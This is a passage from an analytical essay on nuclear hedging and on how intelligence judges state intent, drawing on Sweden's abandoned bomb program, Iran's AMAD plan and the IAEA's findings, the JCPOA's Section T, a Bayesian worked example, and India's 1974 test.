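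Political support for a Swedish bomb had fallen too. In a 1957 poll, 40 percent of Swedes supported one and 36 percent opposed it. By 1965 only 17 percent were in favor and 69 percent against. Opponents argued that a country planning to use nuclear weapons had to expect others to use them against it, perhaps in a preventive attack, as the historian Björn Lundberg (2026) recounts in *Så påverkar Sveriges kärnvapenplaner från kalla kriget dagens försvar*. Erlander came to a similar view, telling his foreign minister, Östen Undén, in 1961 that the weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

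Because the civilian program would no longer supply what a bomb needed, keeping the weapons option now required spending that had no other justification. Military planners wanted to start design work and stockpile heavy water and uranium, at a cost of about 50 million kronor. The government rejected FOA's research plan for this in the 1966 budget, although the sum was fairly small. It granted 3 of the 6 million kronor FOA had requested, and only for other kinds of defense research. Jonter regards this as the practical end of the weapons plans.

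Sweden did not formally give up the weapons option until 1968, when a defense bill declared that nuclear weapons were not in the country's interest. Sweden signed the NPT that August, confirming a choice the government had already made in its budget. FOA closed its plutonium work by 1972, though real protection research continued. Many of its weapons researchers moved to disarmament, where their knowledge helped Swedish negotiators in Geneva.

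### The debate since January 2026

On January 10, 2026, the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* published an article arguing that Swedes had to discuss having their own nuclear weapons. According to OSW, the article questioned whether Sweden could rely on the United States, or on future governments in France and Britain. It also cited Sweden's old weapons program as one of the country's qualifications.

Sweden has not yet returned to hedging. It still has nuclear power plants and a factory that assembles reactor fuel, but no enrichment plant. In a January poll, 17 percent of respondents supported a Swedish bomb and 68 percent opposed it, almost exactly the same as in 1965.

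The government is more interested in its allies' weapons. Sweden joined NATO in 2024, and Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson has confirmed talks with France and Britain about extending their nuclear protection. In February he ruled out permanently stationing nuclear weapons in Sweden in peacetime but said a war would be "a completely different situation", according to SpaceWar. Swedish Gripen fighters also took part in Steadfast Noon, NATO's annual nuclear exercise, which began on October 13 (Regeringskansliet, *Sverige deltar i Steadfast Noon*, 2026).

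## How was weapons work told apart from civilian work in Iran?

Iran, like Sweden, described some of its most sensitive research as protection against a nuclear attack. It set up the Physics Research Centre in Tehran in 1989 and later told inspectors that the center had worked on "nuclear defence" and advised the defense ministry. But other governments told the IAEA that the center had managed an undeclared nuclear program (IAEA, 2011).

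Iran was also building a large enrichment plant, so investigators had to judge both enrichment and weaponization. Enrichment can be explained as a way to make reactor fuel, but far fewer weaponization activities have a plausible civilian use. Iran still claimed a civilian or conventional military purpose for much of that work, or denied doing it, and inspectors spent more than a decade checking its answers.

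An Iranian dissident group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, points out that Iran's agreement with the IAEA then required it to declare a new plant only six months before nuclear material arrived, so building Natanz in secret was not in itself a breach. But inspectors soon found breaches, including experiments with undeclared nuclear material that went back to the late 1970s. In November 2003 the IAEA reported "no evidence" that any of this was connected with a weapons program. American intelligence later concluded that Iranian military bodies had been working on a bomb until that autumn. Inspectors mainly account for nuclear material, and the weapons work had apparently used little or none.

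### The AMAD plan

By the early 2000s Iran had brought the center's work into the AMAD plan, under Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Most of what the IAEA knew about the plan in 2011 came from more than a thousand pages of reports, letters, videos and drawings that one government had supplied. These materials described work on a source of uranium for secret enrichment, on high explosives, and on fitting a new payload to a missile.

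Countries mine uranium for reactors, and armies test explosives and design conventional warheads, so each activity looks less alarming on its own. As late as May 2008, the IAEA could not show Iran a link between the uranium project and the missile project. It later saw documents that connected them. That link was more incriminating than any single experiment, because a plan to put enriched uranium into a missile payload has no innocent explanation.

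In 2008 Iran responded with a 117-page paper that dismissed the documents as forgeries but confirmed some of the names, places and organizations in them. Forgery was a serious possibility while so much of the evidence came from one government. But the documents were consistent with further information from more than ten states, interviews with people involved, and the IAEA's own research. The IAEA judged the information to be "overall, credible".

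Senior officials stopped the AMAD plan abruptly in late 2003. According to the governments that informed the IAEA, staff stayed on to write up their results, and Iran then cleaned or disposed of equipment and workplaces to leave little sign of their purpose. Iran also cleared the Physics Research Centre's whole site, saying that it was returning the land to the city. Destroying this evidence also made it much harder to prove that Iran had stopped the work.

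### The 2007 estimate

In 2005, the American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In a later joint assessment, the National Intelligence Council's *National Intelligence Estimate* (2007), they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. They had moderate confidence that Iran had not restarted it by mid-2007. They did not know whether Iran intended to develop nuclear weapons, but they thought it was at least keeping the option open.

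A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design, weaponization and secret work on uranium, excluding the enrichment that Iran had declared. The agencies had found that Iran halted the weapons work while its declared enrichment continued. They estimated that Iran could probably make enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015.

According to Treverton, almost nobody noticed the footnote. President George W. Bush called the estimate's opening line "eye-popping" and thought it weakened foreign support for new sanctions. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, declared a great victory. But Washington had been trying to stop the declared enrichment, because the supply of fissile material would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. Treverton thinks the estimate should have opened with a clear warning that it did not cover the civilian program. That is good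 advice, but he goes too far in treating weapon design as a well-understood engineering chore, since American officials later expected weaponization to take Iran about a year.

A nearly final draft of the estimate in June 2007 still repeated the 2005 view. When new intelligence arrived, the analysts delayed the estimate to check whether Iran had planted the information. The finished document had 140 pages, 1,500 source notes and an annex on other ways to interpret the new intelligence. Senior officials repeated the estimate's main findings until at least early 2012.

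The reason for the halt was less certain. The estimate attributed it to international pressure after Iran's secret nuclear work was exposed. Henry Kissinger suggested that the American invasion of neighboring Iraq had frightened Iran's leaders into restraint. Both explanations fit the dates, and both imply that Iran might resume the work if the pressure or the fear faded. Critics also asked how soon anyone would notice a restart, since the agencies had taken four years to detect the halt.

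### How Iran explained the evidence

In July 2015, on the day Iran and six powers concluded the nuclear deal, Iran and the IAEA agreed to settle the old questions by the end of the year. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) compares Iran's answers with the evidence in twelve areas. These are the main ones:

| Evidence | Iran's explanation | How well it held up in 2015 |
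|---|---|---|
| An organization to manage the work | There was no coordinated weapons program and no AMAD plan | Poorly: Iran itself confirmed much of the information about the organizations |
| Attempts to buy specialized equipment | A camera inquiry was for conventional purposes, and Iran never bought the camera; it denied another attempted purchase | Unresolved |
| A uranium mine at Gchine | It was part of the declared program | Well: activities there matched Iran's declarations |
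| Specialized detonators | Safer handling of explosives, and later oil and gas work | Partly: such uses exist, but Iran's account of its reasons did not fit |
| Systems for setting off explosives at several points | Conventional weapons | Partly: a small number of other uses exist |
| A building at the Parchin military site | Storage of chemicals for explosives | Poorly: samples and satellite images did not support it |
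| Computer models of a nuclear device | Iran had never made any | Poorly: the IAEA concluded that it had, though the work was incomplete |
| Neutron sources | Iran had done only general neutron research | Unresolved: one sign of weapons work was weaker than the IAEA had thought |
| Fitting a new payload to a missile | The documents were forgeries | Weakened: the IAEA confirmed that two of the workshops in the documents existed |

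The detonators had a plausible civilian use, but Iran's explanations did not all fit the dates of the program. Iran said that its defense ministry had wanted safer detonators because of accidents with explosives. In 2014 it gave the IAEA a list of five accidents, but they were unrelated to the detonator program and did not match its dates. A second list, in October 2015, had six accidents from the right period, although at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also pointed to its oil and gas industry, and the IAEA agreed that the industry can use such detonators. But Iran itself said that the industry first asked for them around 2007, several years after the work began.

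At Parchin, the IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a large chamber in a building in 2000 for explosive tests related to a weapon. In February 2012 it asked to visit the building. Over the next three years, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. When the head of the IAEA went inside in September 2015, there was no chamber. Samples showed no trace of the explosive chemicals that Iran said it had stored there. They did contain two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material. The IAEA could reject Iran's explanation, but it could not prove what had happened in the building.

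Conventional military explanations were especially useful to Iran because they gave it a respectable reason to refuse inspectors' questions, whereas a civilian explanation is usually expected to be open to checking. Iran refused to discuss some of its computer modeling of explosives on the ground that the work had a strong conventional military side. That may have been true, and few armies would show foreign inspectors how their munitions work.

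Some of Iran's explanations were odd but possible. A foreign specialist who had spent much of his career in another country's nuclear weapons program was in Iran from 1996 to 2001. Iran confirmed this and said he had worked on making nanodiamonds, which manufacturers do produce with explosives. He was also an expert in explosive technology relevant to nuclear weapons, so he could have been working on nanodiamonds, weapons, or both.

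The IAEA concluded in a report that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003, and that some activities continued afterwards. It found that none of this work had gone beyond feasibility studies, scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. The agency had no credible sign that the work continued after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material to it. World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015) says the agency's board adopted a resolution on the report in December 2015.

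### Weapons work as scientific study

After 2003 much of the research became harder to classify because Iran moved it to places where similar work was normal. Fakhrizadeh took charge of a new defense research body. Governments told the IAEA that it had at least seven centers. Its projects were open and had conventional military uses, though some could also have helped with a nuclear weapon. The centers used university laboratories and student researchers, and in 2008 Fakhrizadeh became head of a university of technology in Tehran.

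A physicist who models explosions under a secret military plan is probably working on a nuclear weapon, but similar calculations in a university department could be for a nuclear weapon, a conventional munition or an academic paper. An inspector who interviewed the students might not find out which, because the students might not know why anyone wanted their results.

Iran used the ambiguity between academic and weapons research when the IAEA asked about published papers on neutron calculations. It attributed the papers to one researcher's past and present work, and in April 2015 it let inspectors examine that person's doctoral thesis. The IAEA noticed that some of the published Iranian work matched text and figures in the suspected weapons studies. The thesis was real, but that does not show that its author's purpose was only academic.

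The new arrangement also made it less clear what counted as a "program". In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged, with moderate confidence, that Iran had not resumed weapons work. In 2015 the IAEA found that Iran had modeled a nuclear device on computers sometime between 2005 and 2009. Both findings can be right if a few researchers were doing calculations without a plan to build anything. But then "Iran has no weapons program" means only that nobody was coordinating the work, and a government can resume coordination much faster than it can train new physicists.

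### The archive Israel seized

On April 30, 2018, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced that Israeli agents had taken a large collection of nuclear records out of Iran. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials estimated to be a fifth of the whole archive. Arnold, Bunn and their colleagues were part of a Harvard team that examined material in Israel at the government's invitation. Israel had a stake in what they saw, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* notes that team members were open about the limits of their visit.

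Arnold and colleagues' most important finding concerns intent. They report that the documents contained an approved and budgeted plan to make five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test. At least one document indicated that a committee had approved the manufacture of weapons. Its members included Mohammad Khatami, then president, and Hassan Rouhani, who was president when the 2015 deal was made. The IAEA's phrase "feasibility and scientific studies" may fairly describe how far the engineers had got, but it badly understates what they had been told to do.

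Iran's written plan, which included a budget, settles whether it had a weapons program before 2003 about as well as any evidence could. No sample from Parchin could have established this. Nobody has found such a plan for Japan.

The archive also undermined Iran's account of the Gchine uranium mine. In 2015 the IAEA had accepted that activities there matched Iran's declarations. But the seized files included a presentation on the mine that Iranian staff had prepared under the AMAD plan, according to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank that studies nuclear programs. The institute adds that Iran had used falsified documents to support its account, which many people at the IAEA believed. *Anatomy of Iran's Deception and How Iran Benefited*, by Albright, Heinonen and colleagues, uses the mine as a case study of how Iran deceived inspectors.

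The files are much less conclusive about the years after 2003. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Breaking Up and Reorienting Iran’s Nuclear Weapons Program* argues that Iran continued weaponization work but divided it into open and secret parts. Anything officials could plausibly present as civilian would continue openly at universities and research institutes, and the rest would stay secret. *Overview of Nuclear Archive Findings and Policy Steps* similarly concludes that Iran downsized and concealed the program without ending it. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* describes the secret part as smaller than before but still coordinated, which contradicts the IAEA's finding that activities after 2003 were not part of a coordinated effort.

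Arnold and colleagues are more cautious and say that the archive does not settle what Iran has done since 2003. Their reading is better, because a 2003 plan to keep working in secret is strong evidence of what officials wanted then but cannot show what anyone was doing in 2010. Iran most likely stopped trying to build five bombs but kept the people and some of the research, so "halt" is only partly accurate.

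### Section T

The 2015 deal went further than the NPT by naming weaponization activities that Iran would not carry out. The list is in Section T of its first annex, in the text published by the UN Security Council (2016):

| Activity | Could Iran get permission? |
|---|---|
| Using computer models to simulate a nuclear explosive device | No |
| Working on multi-point explosive detonation systems suitable for such a device | Yes, for non-nuclear purposes and under monitoring |
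| Working on certain equipment for observing explosions | Yes, for non-nuclear purposes and under monitoring |
| Working on explosively driven neutron sources | No |

The permission requirement addressed some of the disputes of the previous decade. If Iran wanted one of the covered technologies for ordinary industry, it would first need approval from the Joint Commission, where the deal's parties met. Iran could no longer develop the technology and explain why only after inspectors had found out. Making such a system without permission would break the deal, whatever the system was for.

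Checking for weapons work was harder. If the IAEA had concerns about an undeclared site, it would first ask Iran for an explanation and could then request access. The two sides had 14 days to reach an arrangement. If they failed, the Joint Commission had seven days to advise on a solution, if necessary by a vote of five of its eight members, and Iran had three more to carry it out, for a total of 24 days. Traces of an experiment might still be found in a contaminated building after that time, but computer modeling need not leave any.

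Critics of the deal claimed in 2017 that the IAEA could not verify Section T. Blanc (2017) replied in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* that the agency believed its normal powers covered 90 to 95 percent of the task, and that it could use the access procedure for the rest. The rules applied anywhere in Iran, including oil exploration laboratories, which also use multi-point detonation systems. The IAEA's director general, Yukiya Amano, had said "our tools are limited" and asked for clarification, but Russia did not want the agency to gain new powers for this work.

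IAEA technical managers also wanted a detailed list of equipment that should cause concern. Blanc opposed this because an exact limit might in effect permit Iran to work just below it. He preferred to let inspectors judge each case in context. His objection is a good one, but inspectors who rely on context must persuade other governments that their suspicion is reasonable, and Iran had years of practice in offering other explanations.

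The Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Likely Violations of Section T* argues that Iran probably broke the ban on computer modeling after the deal took effect in 2016. It also says that such work is easy to disguise with a cover story. This supports the paper's concern about violations, but it also weakens the evidence for them, because a suspicious publication can't prove very much if innocent and forbidden modeling look alike. For the same reason, the ban was probably the hardest of Section T's prohibitions to enforce, even though it was the clearest.

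### Undecided, or too close?

By the spring of 2025, US agencies and Israel were drawing different conclusions from Iran's nuclear program, though neither disputed its capability. In March, Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorized the weapons program he suspended in 2003. Murphy reports that the IAEA also had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program. Israel and the US government, however, argued that Iran was getting too close to being able to produce a weapon.

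These positions are compatible, because Gabbard was addressing whether Iran had decided to build a bomb, and Israel was objecting to how little time would be left once it did. With Iran's breakout time down to perhaps a week, a government that waited for proof of a decision might learn of it too late to stop the enrichment. This is an argument for attacking a capability, but it is not evidence that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and weaponization would still have taken months or more.

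Israel began bombing on June 13, and the United States soon joined in. Over 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Until then, the IAEA had been able to visit all of Iran's declared nuclear sites. The strikes set back Iran's enrichment and ended that access, which had been the best public source of information about the enrichment work.

### The war and the missing uranium

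The United States and Israel went back to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and again bombed its main nuclear sites. In August, Iran was still keeping inspectors out of its most sensitive sites, according to ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

Experts think most of the 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 percent survived the strikes and is near Isfahan. According to ynet, the Institute for Science and International Security estimates that 265 to 287 kg may be buried there and up to 80 kg could be at the Fordow enrichment plant, with the rest at Natanz. Nobody has confirmed the Fordow figure. The material is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without large vehicles if it could get into the tunnels.

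Reports differ on whether Iran can recover the uranium stored in tunnels at Isfahan. In June, Al Bawaba's *Too deep even for Iran* (2026) relayed a CNN report, based on five sources familiar with American intelligence, that Iran had collapsed parts of the tunnels and mined the entrances. Iran would need heavy excavators and mine clearance to recover the uranium. By August, however, American agencies reportedly believed that Iranians could still reach it through a narrow opening. Iran may have left itself a way in or dug one since, or one of the reports may be wrong. Satellites apparently cannot settle the question, though inspectors on the ground probably could.

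The mines are also poor evidence of intent. Iran had good reason to fear a raid, since the US military considered seizing the uranium in mid-May and judged the operation too dangerous. A government would protect its material this way whether it wanted a bomb later or something to trade in negotiations. The blocked tunnels do suggest that Iran was not rushing to enrich that uranium in June.

President Trump said in September that Iran had wanted nuclear weapons and had been "very close to obtaining" them, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). This goes well beyond what his intelligence director told Congress in 2025. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by ynet, makes the narrower claim that Iran's capability "is largely still there". In October Vice President JD Vance told Reuters that Iran would have to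 make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity to end the war. Such a cut would be hard to verify while Iran keeps inspectors out of its most sensitive sites.

Iran's intentions may have changed as well. Al-Monitor suggests that the war may be strengthening the case inside Iran for building a bomb, which is plausible but does not show that anyone has decided to build one. The 2025 American judgment rested partly on Ali Khamenei's refusal to restart the weapons program, and Mojtaba Khamenei, who is now supreme leader, could decide differently.

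## What can evidence of intent show when a state has not decided?

In January 2012 American intelligence officials told the Senate that Iran was keeping open the option to build nuclear weapons, but that "we do not know" whether it would eventually decide to do so, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Top 4 threats against America*. In October 2024 they still assessed that Iran's supreme leader had not decided to resume the weapons program, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. Their answer may have stayed much the same for twelve years because it was correct, rather than because intelligence had failed.

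If a hedging state's leaders have not decided, there is no hidden decision for a spy to find. Even a foreign intelligence service that recruited the leader's closest adviser and read every memorandum could report, at best, that the matter was still open. More sources would make analysts surer of this, but they could not reveal what the leader will choose next year, because the leader doesn't know either.

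Lord Butler, who reviewed British intelligence on weapons of mass destruction in 2004, wrote that intelligence can uncover secrets but cannot turn a mystery into a secret. In the passage quoted by Geopolitic.ro (2024), he counted an enemy's intentions among the secrets and a leader's true beliefs among the mysteries. This classification fits a government that has formed an intention, but if it has not, its intentions are a mystery too. In Treverton's version of the distinction, from *Risks and Riddles* in Smithsonian Magazine, a mystery has no definite answer yet because the answer depends on future interactions among many factors.

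Good sources inside an undecided government are still valuable, though more for influencing its decision than for predicting it. They can report who wants the bomb, who opposes it, and what might change their minds. According to the 2012 American assessment, Iran's leaders weighed costs and benefits, which gave other countries a chance to influence them.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an analyst's confidence in each explanation. The analyst multiplies each explanation's initial probability by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

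Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country's nuclear program is purely civilian, a 40 percent chance that the country is an undecided hedger, and a 10 percent chance that it is a builder, meaning that it has decided to make a bomb. The analyst then learns that it has an enrichment plant much larger than its reactors seem to need. This is an intent indicator, an observable fact that people take as evidence of what a state plans to do. Say that a civilian program would have such a plant with probability 0.2, and a hedger or a builder with probability 0.9. (All these numbers are invented.)

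The multiplication gives 0.10 for civilian, 0.36 for hedger and 0.09 for builder. Dividing each by their total, 0.55, gives 18, 65 and 16 percent. The table continues the calculation with further indicators of the same strength, and then with one of a different kind:

| Evidence | Civilian | Hedger | Builder | Hedger to builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 |
| One indicator | 18% | 65% | 16% | 4 to 1 |
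| Two indicators | 5% | 76% | 19% | 4 to 1 |
| Three indicators | 1% | 79% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
| Three, and the country casts a bomb core | Under 1% | 29% | 71% | 1 to 2.5 |
| Three, and a search finds no such casting | 1% | 87% | 11% | 7.6 to 1 |

Three indicators nearly rule out a civilian program, but the hedger remains four times as likely as the builder, and a hundred more indicators like these would not change that ratio. The probability of a builder has doubled from 10 to 20 percent only because the analyst has learned that the program is probably not civilian and has divided the lost probability between the other two explanations in the old proportion. A minister might mistake the increase for a sign that the country has made a decision.

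Casting a core is different because few hedgers would do it. The table assumes that the probability of observing it is 0.01 for a civilian program, 0.05 for a hedger and 0.5 for a builder. A single sighting therefore makes a builder the more likely explanation. A search that finds nothing is also informative, but less so, because half of all builders would not have reached that step or would have hidden it.

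*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles originally written for CIA analysts, uses the term "diagnosticity" for how well a piece of evidence distinguishes between explanations. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* compares weak evidence to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Heuer recommends checking one piece of evidence at a time against every explanation, because analysts who start from a favorite explanation will find plenty of facts that fit it.

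The calculation also shows why some arguments about intent never end. Suppose a second analyst started with the builder at 40 percent and the hedger at 10. After the same three indicators, this analyst would still consider the builder four times as likely as the hedger. Both analysts would feel that the evidence had supported them, but it would not have helped settle their disagreement.

This example also assumes that the indicators are independent, which real indicators rarely are. Three reports about the same enrichment plant are closer to one indicator than to three, so even the evidence that a program is not civilian may be weaker than it looks.

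### Why indicators fail

Evidence of intent can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

The indicator may fit both readings, as the enrichment plant did. Hedgers do much of what builders do, since the option to build is worth little unless most of the work is finished. Analysts therefore have to look for something a hedger would be unlikely to do, because collecting more of the same evidence doesn't help.

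The state may also know what outsiders are looking for and control what they see. Suppose the builder in the example learns that foreign agencies are looking for a bomb core, and hides the work so well that the chance of a sighting falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A search that finds nothing would then raise the odds that the state is hedging only from 4 to 1 to about 4.2 to 1. Even after a sighting, the state would be twice as likely to be a hedger as a builder. A hedger that wants to look dangerous can also stage activity for satellites to photograph, so that outsiders mistake it for a builder.

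Heuer warns against dismissing deception just because nobody has found evidence of it, since good deception leaves little evidence. He would keep the possibility open at least until a systematic search has found nothing. Without that condition, analysts could treat the absence of evidence as proof of the other side's cunning.

Leaders can also delay or hide the decision itself to guard against foreign spying or attack. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, said that Iran's supreme leader had not ordered a weapon because he first wanted a program too well protected for Israel to destroy. Zenko, in *Would We Know if Iran Decides to Build a Bomb?*, pointed out that if a leader would never give a formal order for fear that foreigners would detect it, the order would no longer work as a red line, and any attack would be aimed at a latent capability instead of a weapons program. Levite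 and Dalton add that leaders may mislead their own colleagues in formal meetings if they suspect that outsiders could learn what was said. A spy who stole a genuine transcript could therefore still be wrong about the leader's aims.

Finally, intent may change after someone has correctly observed it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a hedger will decide to build within a year. After three indicators, the chance that the country is a builder today is 20 percent, but the chance that it will be one by the end of the year is about 28 percent, assuming no builder changes its mind. Better intelligence about the country's present intent would not remove the extra eight points. The remedies are to check often and to give the country reasons not to build a bomb.

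### Governments that want different things

The example so far has treated the state as a single decision-maker. In *Has Iran Decided to Build the Bomb?*, the French strategist Bruno Tertrais (2007) describes how France came close to a bomb without ever making a clear political decision to build one. The heads of its atomic energy commission opposed the bomb, but their deputies held the real power and steered the program towards it. Prime Minister Pierre Mendès-France made a decision in principle in December 1954, but his government fell a few weeks later and the decision was never officially confirmed, as it needed to be.

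By 1956 France was building two reactors that could produce weapons-grade plutonium, and stopping would have been expensive and politically painful. A reprocessing plant opened in January 1958. That April, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard secretly ordered preparations for a test in 1960, partly to make the program hard to reverse. Tertrais thinks France might still not have built an arsenal if Charles de Gaulle had not come to power.

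A foreign agent in Paris in the mid-1950s could have heard sincere but contradictory statements about French intentions from different officials. France had told the United Nations in 1946 that its research was "purely peaceful" and never withdrew that statement, but its lawyers argued internally that the statement was not binding.

Levite and Dalton note that technical staff may also go further than their political leaders know or have authorized. An analyst who asks what such a state intends will probably hear the view of whichever faction their best source belongs to. It is more useful to ask who controls the money and the plants, and whether anyone who objects could stop them.

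### Judging the option instead of the intention

Tertrais concludes that asking whether a country has decided to build the bomb "may be pointless", and that its capabilities and its investment in the program matter more. This goes slightly too far, because anyone who had read Gaillard's order in April 1958 would have learned something important that the reactors could not show. But the reactors were visible evidence of an option at least two years before the order.

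Heuer suggests asking whether to combine two explanations when almost no evidence separates them, which supports Tertrais in one respect. In the worked example, the analyst cannot confidently tell a hedger from a builder, but after three indicators can be 99 percent sure that the country is one or the other. A government can act on that by limiting stocks of fissile material, asking for more inspections, or offering security guarantees, without waiting to learn what the country has decided.

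The drawback of judging the option to build, rather than intent, is that hedgers and builders may need opposite treatment. A threat that might stop a builder could convince a hedger's leaders that they need the bomb. Levite and Dalton also argue that motives matter more as a state nears the threshold they set, three to six months from a device. At that point there is little capability left to limit, and the remaining danger depends mostly on what the leaders choose. Judging the option therefore works best early, when other governments still have time to limit it.

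### Steps that only a builder needs

Another approach is to still look for evidence of a decision, but only in activities that civilian programs and most hedgers have no reason to pursue. Dalton and Hoffman, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, propose a "nuclear firewall" that sorts activities into those strongly associated with weapons, those fully consistent with peaceful use, and ambiguous ones, which would be judged by how open the state is about them.

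Levite and Dalton want intelligence agencies to pay much closer attention to weaponization, delivery systems and military preparations, and to study the cover stories states use for them. They would also check whether an activity is the right size for its stated purpose, whether separate activities together form a route to a weapon, and whether the program has the ordinary features of a civilian one, such as safety rules and liability arrangements. A missing safety plan proves little by itself, but a state faking a whole civilian industry has to reproduce many such details correctly.

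However, a nuclear glossary from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, calls bomb-making activities "lagging indicators" of intent that may appear too late for others to respond. It recommends watching for earlier moves, such as a state taking highly enriched uranium to a site without inspectors. A finished bomb core is strong evidence of a decision, unlike an enrichment plant, which is early but weak evidence, but the core may appear only a few weeks before the bomb.

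### Warning time

A government can instead estimate how long it would have to respond if the state did decide. This warning time is the breakout time minus the delay in detection, and estimating it doesn't require knowing what anyone intends.

Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, estimated the delays for Iran in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, published shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal. If Iran made no attempt at concealment, inspectors would notice within about two weeks at worst. If it did conceal the move, they would probably need environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyze, and then a second set to confirm the result, which would take at least another month. For a breakout that ends with enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, his figures imply these warning times:

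| Breakout time | Warning if detection takes two weeks | Warning if detection takes three months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 11½ months | 9 months |
| 6 months | 5½ months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 2½ months | None |

The deal aimed for a breakout time of twelve months. Heinonen thought that Iran, with the centrifuges it was then running, would need six to seven months starting from natural uranium, or about three using its stock of low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action, so even these figures slightly overstate the time available to respond.

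The state can also choose when to take the step that others are most likely to notice. Albright (2024), in *How quickly could Iran make nuclear weapons today?*, estimated that Iran could make a crude weapon in six months. It could do most of the weaponization first, in small, disguised facilities, and leave its inspected uranium alone until the fourth month. Inspectors would probably notice when Iran took the uranium, but it could delay them for a few weeks by claiming a fire or an accident. Other countries would then have less than two months' warning.

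Albright's six months may be too short, since American officials had estimated in 2022 that weaponization would take about a year. But a longer timeline makes little difference to the warning time. Iran could leave the uranium untouched until the tenth month, and the warning would still be less than two months. In this scenario the warning depends on how much work remains after the detectable step, so keeping a state's uranium stock small and weakly enriched protects other countries better than relying on weaponization to be slow.

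### Does this make every advanced state a suspect?

In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024), Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, calls latency "ubiquitous" because almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it really wanted to. Judging states by capability would therefore put Germany and the Netherlands on the same list as Iran, which seems both unfair and useless. An innocent state could not easily prove its innocence either. The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that states routinely lack the information they would need to be convinced that their rivals mean them no harm.

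The best reply is that inspectors can check a capability without accusing anyone, just as auditors examine honest banks. The IAEA (2014) analyzes possible routes to a weapon without considering intent. It uses the same procedures for all states with the same type of safeguards agreement and adjusts its inspections using a fixed list of six factors, including the state's nuclear facilities and technical abilities, how well it cooperates, and the agency's past experience there. A country with a large nuclear industry therefore gets more attention than one without, but it can make the inspectors' work easier by being open.

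Levite and Dalton similarly want any new rules to apply to all states in principle, but to add obligations only for those that expand their fuel-cycle activities in ways that suggest they are moving towards the threshold. Under such a rule, Germany would have to explain an unusual stock of highly enriched uranium just as Iran would.

Ford thinks the details of each case matter. Germany's part in a European enrichment company does not worry him, because Germany is not especially close to a weapon and does not destabilize its region, whereas Iran was close and did destabilize its region. Inspectors can partly check how close a state is to a weapon, but judging which governments are dangerous requires judging their intent again, and rivals will not agree on that. For example, Ford suggests that Japan's plutonium might usefully deter China, but Chinese officials are unlikely to see that as a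 benefit.

Capability is a fair basis for inspections and for limits that apply to every state. It is a much weaker basis for sanctions or bombing, because a state can have the capability without having broken a promise or made a decision. A government that wants to punish a state should have evidence of that state's actions, such as hiding material or obstructing inspectors.

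## Why did intelligence services misjudge states near the threshold?

The United States began watching India's nuclear program in the 1950s, with spies, satellites and intercepted messages, but India's nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998 still surprised it. Richelson (2006) notes in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* that the official explanations for the two failures were strikingly similar. Indian leaders had decided to test before each surprise, so there was a decision that intelligence services could, in principle, discover, whereas a hedger that is still undecided has not made one.

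### India's "peaceful" explosion

On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. American analysts had expected India to claim that a "peaceful" explosion kept this promise. The State Department had told India in 1970 that nobody could distinguish such an explosion from a weapons test.

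American officials knew that India could build a nuclear device. In August 1972 American intelligence agencies estimated that India could have one within a few days to a year of deciding to build it, and they put the chances of a decision to test at "roughly even". According to the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), the agencies had received a series of credible secret reports that a test was coming. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat, Ryohei Murata, had also told the State Department that India had decided to test and would do so in the Thar Desert. He was right about the place and nearly right about the decision, but American officials discounted his account because it was not his ministry's official view.

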